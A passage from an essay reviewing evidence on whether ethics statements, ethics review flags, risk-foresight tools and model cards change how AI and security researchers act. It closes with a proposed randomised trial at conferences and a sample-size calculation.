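Outside such programmes, researchers seem to respond to harm more than they anticipate it. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but* (2023). All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. None looked for them routinely, but only when something required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement.

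Thirteen people described how an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions. Five consulted experts, three adjusted the project, three found a new research direction and three dropped a project or idea; one person did two of these. One changed topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the research. A doctoral student recalled a supervisor rejecting an idea because people could use it to do harm. Another researcher had worked on a computer-vision project that made spying easier for the US National Security Agency, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

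The interviews rely on the memories of a small group, and people may more readily remember the times they behaved responsibly. They give some support for requiring risk statements, since participants rarely considered harms in advance without such a requirement. But the changes participants described mostly followed a visible problem, and several regarded the statements as a formality. One pointed out that a conference statement makes researchers think about harm when they are writing the paper, not when they are designing the study.

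Security researchers gave similarly mixed accounts after USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. More than half said that such sections helped them reflect. One said they had thought more about ethics for that conference than for any other, and now use those notes as a starting point for new papers. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. The same rule can therefore prompt serious thought in one author and none in another, but interviews with 20 volunteers can't establish which is more common.

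*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of papers instead of relying on memory. The papers were submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes all submissions and reviews public. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 and checked by hand whether each had changed in response to the concern.

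| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 teams made changes such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This is a reason to tie promises to a decision that someone can still reverse. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they submit a paper elsewhere.

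The 17% figure is a poor estimate of how often flags change research. Some of the 76 teams might have made the same improvements anyway, which would make the figure too high. But some flags probably called for no change, because reviewers make mistakes and some authors had already taken the suggested precaution. The study also concerns outside objections, so it can't show what authors do after writing their own analysis. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, too few to establish why most of the papers stayed the same.

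### Tools for foreseeing harm

If authors miss dangers because they don't know how to look for them, a better form or exercise might help. But it is hard to show that it changes their plans and doesn't just produce a longer list of dangers.

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of guided exercises developed with 30 researchers, most of them in machine learning. The exercises help people recognise and describe their work's limitations, or weaknesses that could make its findings less reliable. The machine-learning researchers who were interviewed tried them on papers they had already made public. The study reports early signs that participants felt more prepared and more willing to discuss limitations. But its design gave them no chance to change the research, and a limitation differs from a harm to outsiders.

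Other trials have tested people who read a risk analysis. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public used either a short card or a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. All three groups preferred the card, and developers rated its usability at 67 points and the report's at 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. People are more likely to read a format they like, but the participants were doing an exercise and had no real system to change.

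*RiskRAG* (2025) came closer to a practical decision. Its designers asked developers whether they would use a particular model in a chatbot that screens job applicants' CVs. The developers wanted fewer general warnings, more about specific uses, advice on reducing each risk, and an indication of which risks mattered most. The designers then built software that drafts a risk report along these lines from similar models' documentation and a database of real AI incidents. The developers' requests are useful guidance for authors, but they aren't evidence of what readers later do.

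A trial of a foresight tool could fairly easily measure whether the tool changes release plans. Teams would write down what they intended to release, to whom and when. Half would then spend an hour using the tool, and the other half would spend an hour discussing their project without it. All the teams would revise their plans, and the organisers would check months later which plans they had followed. The trial needs the second group because an hour's discussion might be enough to change a plan.

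### Model cards and downloads

The best experiment on users concerns model cards. As part of *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers posted 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose documentation they did not change.

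This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change for models with new cards − change for comparison models

Subtracting the change for the models without new cards removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in downloads. In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the estimated effect was almost zero. In the second batch, downloads rose 29% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the others.

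The researchers' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through it too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

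Even a reliable increase in downloads would show only that a card attracted attention, not that people used the model more safely. A full card explains how to run a model as well as what might go wrong, and the instructions help careless and malicious users too. A warning that worked perfectly might reduce downloads by putting off people for whom the model was unsuitable. To measure safer use, researchers would have to check whether people who saw the warning avoided the uses it described. Few cards include the warnings this test would need. In the same study's wider survey, only 17% of cards had a section on limitations, and only 8% of the completed sections on uses mentioned improper ones.

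Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, though larger studies have looked for the same pattern. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that among the site's top 15,000 models, those with better documentation tended to be more popular. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. Better cards may attract users, or successful developers may have more time to write them. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features, none of which was a discussion of risk. They also point out that downloads include automatic retrievals by other software, in which case no person sees the warnings.

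There is some evidence on how other research groups treat a published risk analysis, and it mostly shows that they copy it. *RiskRAG* found 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face with sections related to risk, and 96% of these had exactly the same text as another card. Some copying is reasonable, because an adapted model often inherits the original's weaknesses. But the adaptation can add an ability that a copied section won't mention. The duplicates show that risk text spreads easily between developers, but not whether precautions spread with it.

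### Why simple comparisons mislead

Careful people may both write better risk analyses and take more precautions, so a difference in precautions between authors who write good analyses and authors who don't wouldn't by itself show that the writing has an effect. Suppose there are 1,000 papers, half by careful teams and half by careless ones, and that 30% of the careful teams and 5% of the careless teams take a countermeasure, whatever they write.

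| | Papers with a detailed analysis | Papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| By careful teams | 400 | 100 |
| By careless teams | 100 | 400 |
| Papers with a countermeasure | 125 | 50 |
| Share with a countermeasure | 25% | 10% |

Papers with a detailed risk analysis are two and a half times as likely to have a countermeasure, even though the analysis did not cause the difference. The gap in countermeasures in Happe and Cito's audit could also have arisen without the analysis causing it.

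Comparing a conference before and after a new rule avoids part of this problem but creates others. For example, NeurIPS changed several rules at once in 2021, so if authors had behaved differently that year, nobody could have known which change was responsible.

A new rule can also change which papers a conference publishes. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected more than 20% of submissions in its first cycle under the 2025 rule, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. The accepted papers would therefore look more conscientious than the previous year's even if no author had behaved differently. Attitudes were also changing before the rule. In the late 2000s, papers at the four leading security conferences hardly ever mentioned ethics, but by 2024 about 22% did. Hantke and colleagues warn that some of this increase may come from growth in research on human behaviour,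 where ethics sections were already normal.

Abandoned projects are the hardest to count, because a team that gives up on a dangerous idea usually leaves no paper. Nishi and colleagues could not match 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn submissions to a later version. Most of these may have been weak papers or papers never posted publicly. But if the ethics flag caused one in ten of those teams to stop, the number of projects that changed would rise from 76 to about 217.

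### A fair test

Conferences could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning authors different instructions. The chairs would first pick out submissions that give outsiders an ability they could misuse. Half of those authors would write a plain statement of the risks. The other half would also have to either name a countermeasure and say who would carry it out and by what date, or explain why none would help.

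If only a plain statement were required, the four researchers who built the flaw-finding agent could write that attackers might misuse it. Under the stricter instructions, they might promise to report all thirty flaws within a week and to keep the exploit-writing code private until the maintainers released patches.

A year later, assessors who didn't know which instructions each team had received would check what the team had done. They could ask the maintainers when they received the reports, and try to download the code. They would have to ignore the statements, since the form would have made almost everyone in the second group name a countermeasure. Papers that share an author should get the same instructions, so that a team doesn't apply the stricter version to all its work.

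The organisers would also have to follow every submission, including rejected or withdrawn ones. If the stricter instructions led more teams to abandon dangerous work, that would be an important result, and a count of published papers would miss it. Nishi and colleagues had to search for later versions as outsiders, but the organisers could write to the authors and ask what became of a project.

The number of papers needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. In Happe and Cito's audit, 15% of papers reported a concrete countermeasure. Suppose the stricter instructions would double that to 30%. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard approximation for the size of each group, where *p*₁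 and *p*₂ are the two shares:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.15 and *p*₂ = 0.30, this is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so the trial needs about 120 papers in each group. If the assessors could not find out what happened to a fifth of the papers, the trial would need to start with 150 in each group. Detecting smaller effects would require many more papers.

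| Share taking a countermeasure after a plain statement | Share under the stricter instructions | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | About 120 |
| 15% | 20% | About 900 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |

The last row is closer to machine learning in general. In Liu and colleagues' sample of NeurIPS discussions from 2021, about 2% described a protective step the authors had already taken. A trial would therefore be much easier in computer security, where more papers describe tools for attack. One conference might not receive 240 suitable submissions in a year, but several could run the trial together.

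This design would show whether asking for a countermeasure works better than asking for a plain statement. Testing whether a plain statement is better than nothing would take a third group with no statement, much like the trial that a commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog proposed for NeurIPS.

The trial would also count precautions without measuring how much harm they prevent, and some precautions are useless. The assessors could learn a little more by checking whether other groups that reuse the code keep its restrictions, which they can often see in public repositories. Misuse is probably too rare and too well hidden to compare across 240 papers, except perhaps for tools that authors run on their own servers, where they can count the harmful requests they block.

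Conferences could start testing their rules with little extra work. Some already collect ethics statements, and they change their instructions so often that half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained. One senior researcher said, "we conduct a little too many experiments without evaluating them." The next time a conference plans a new rule, it could apply it to a random half of the relevant submissions for one year.
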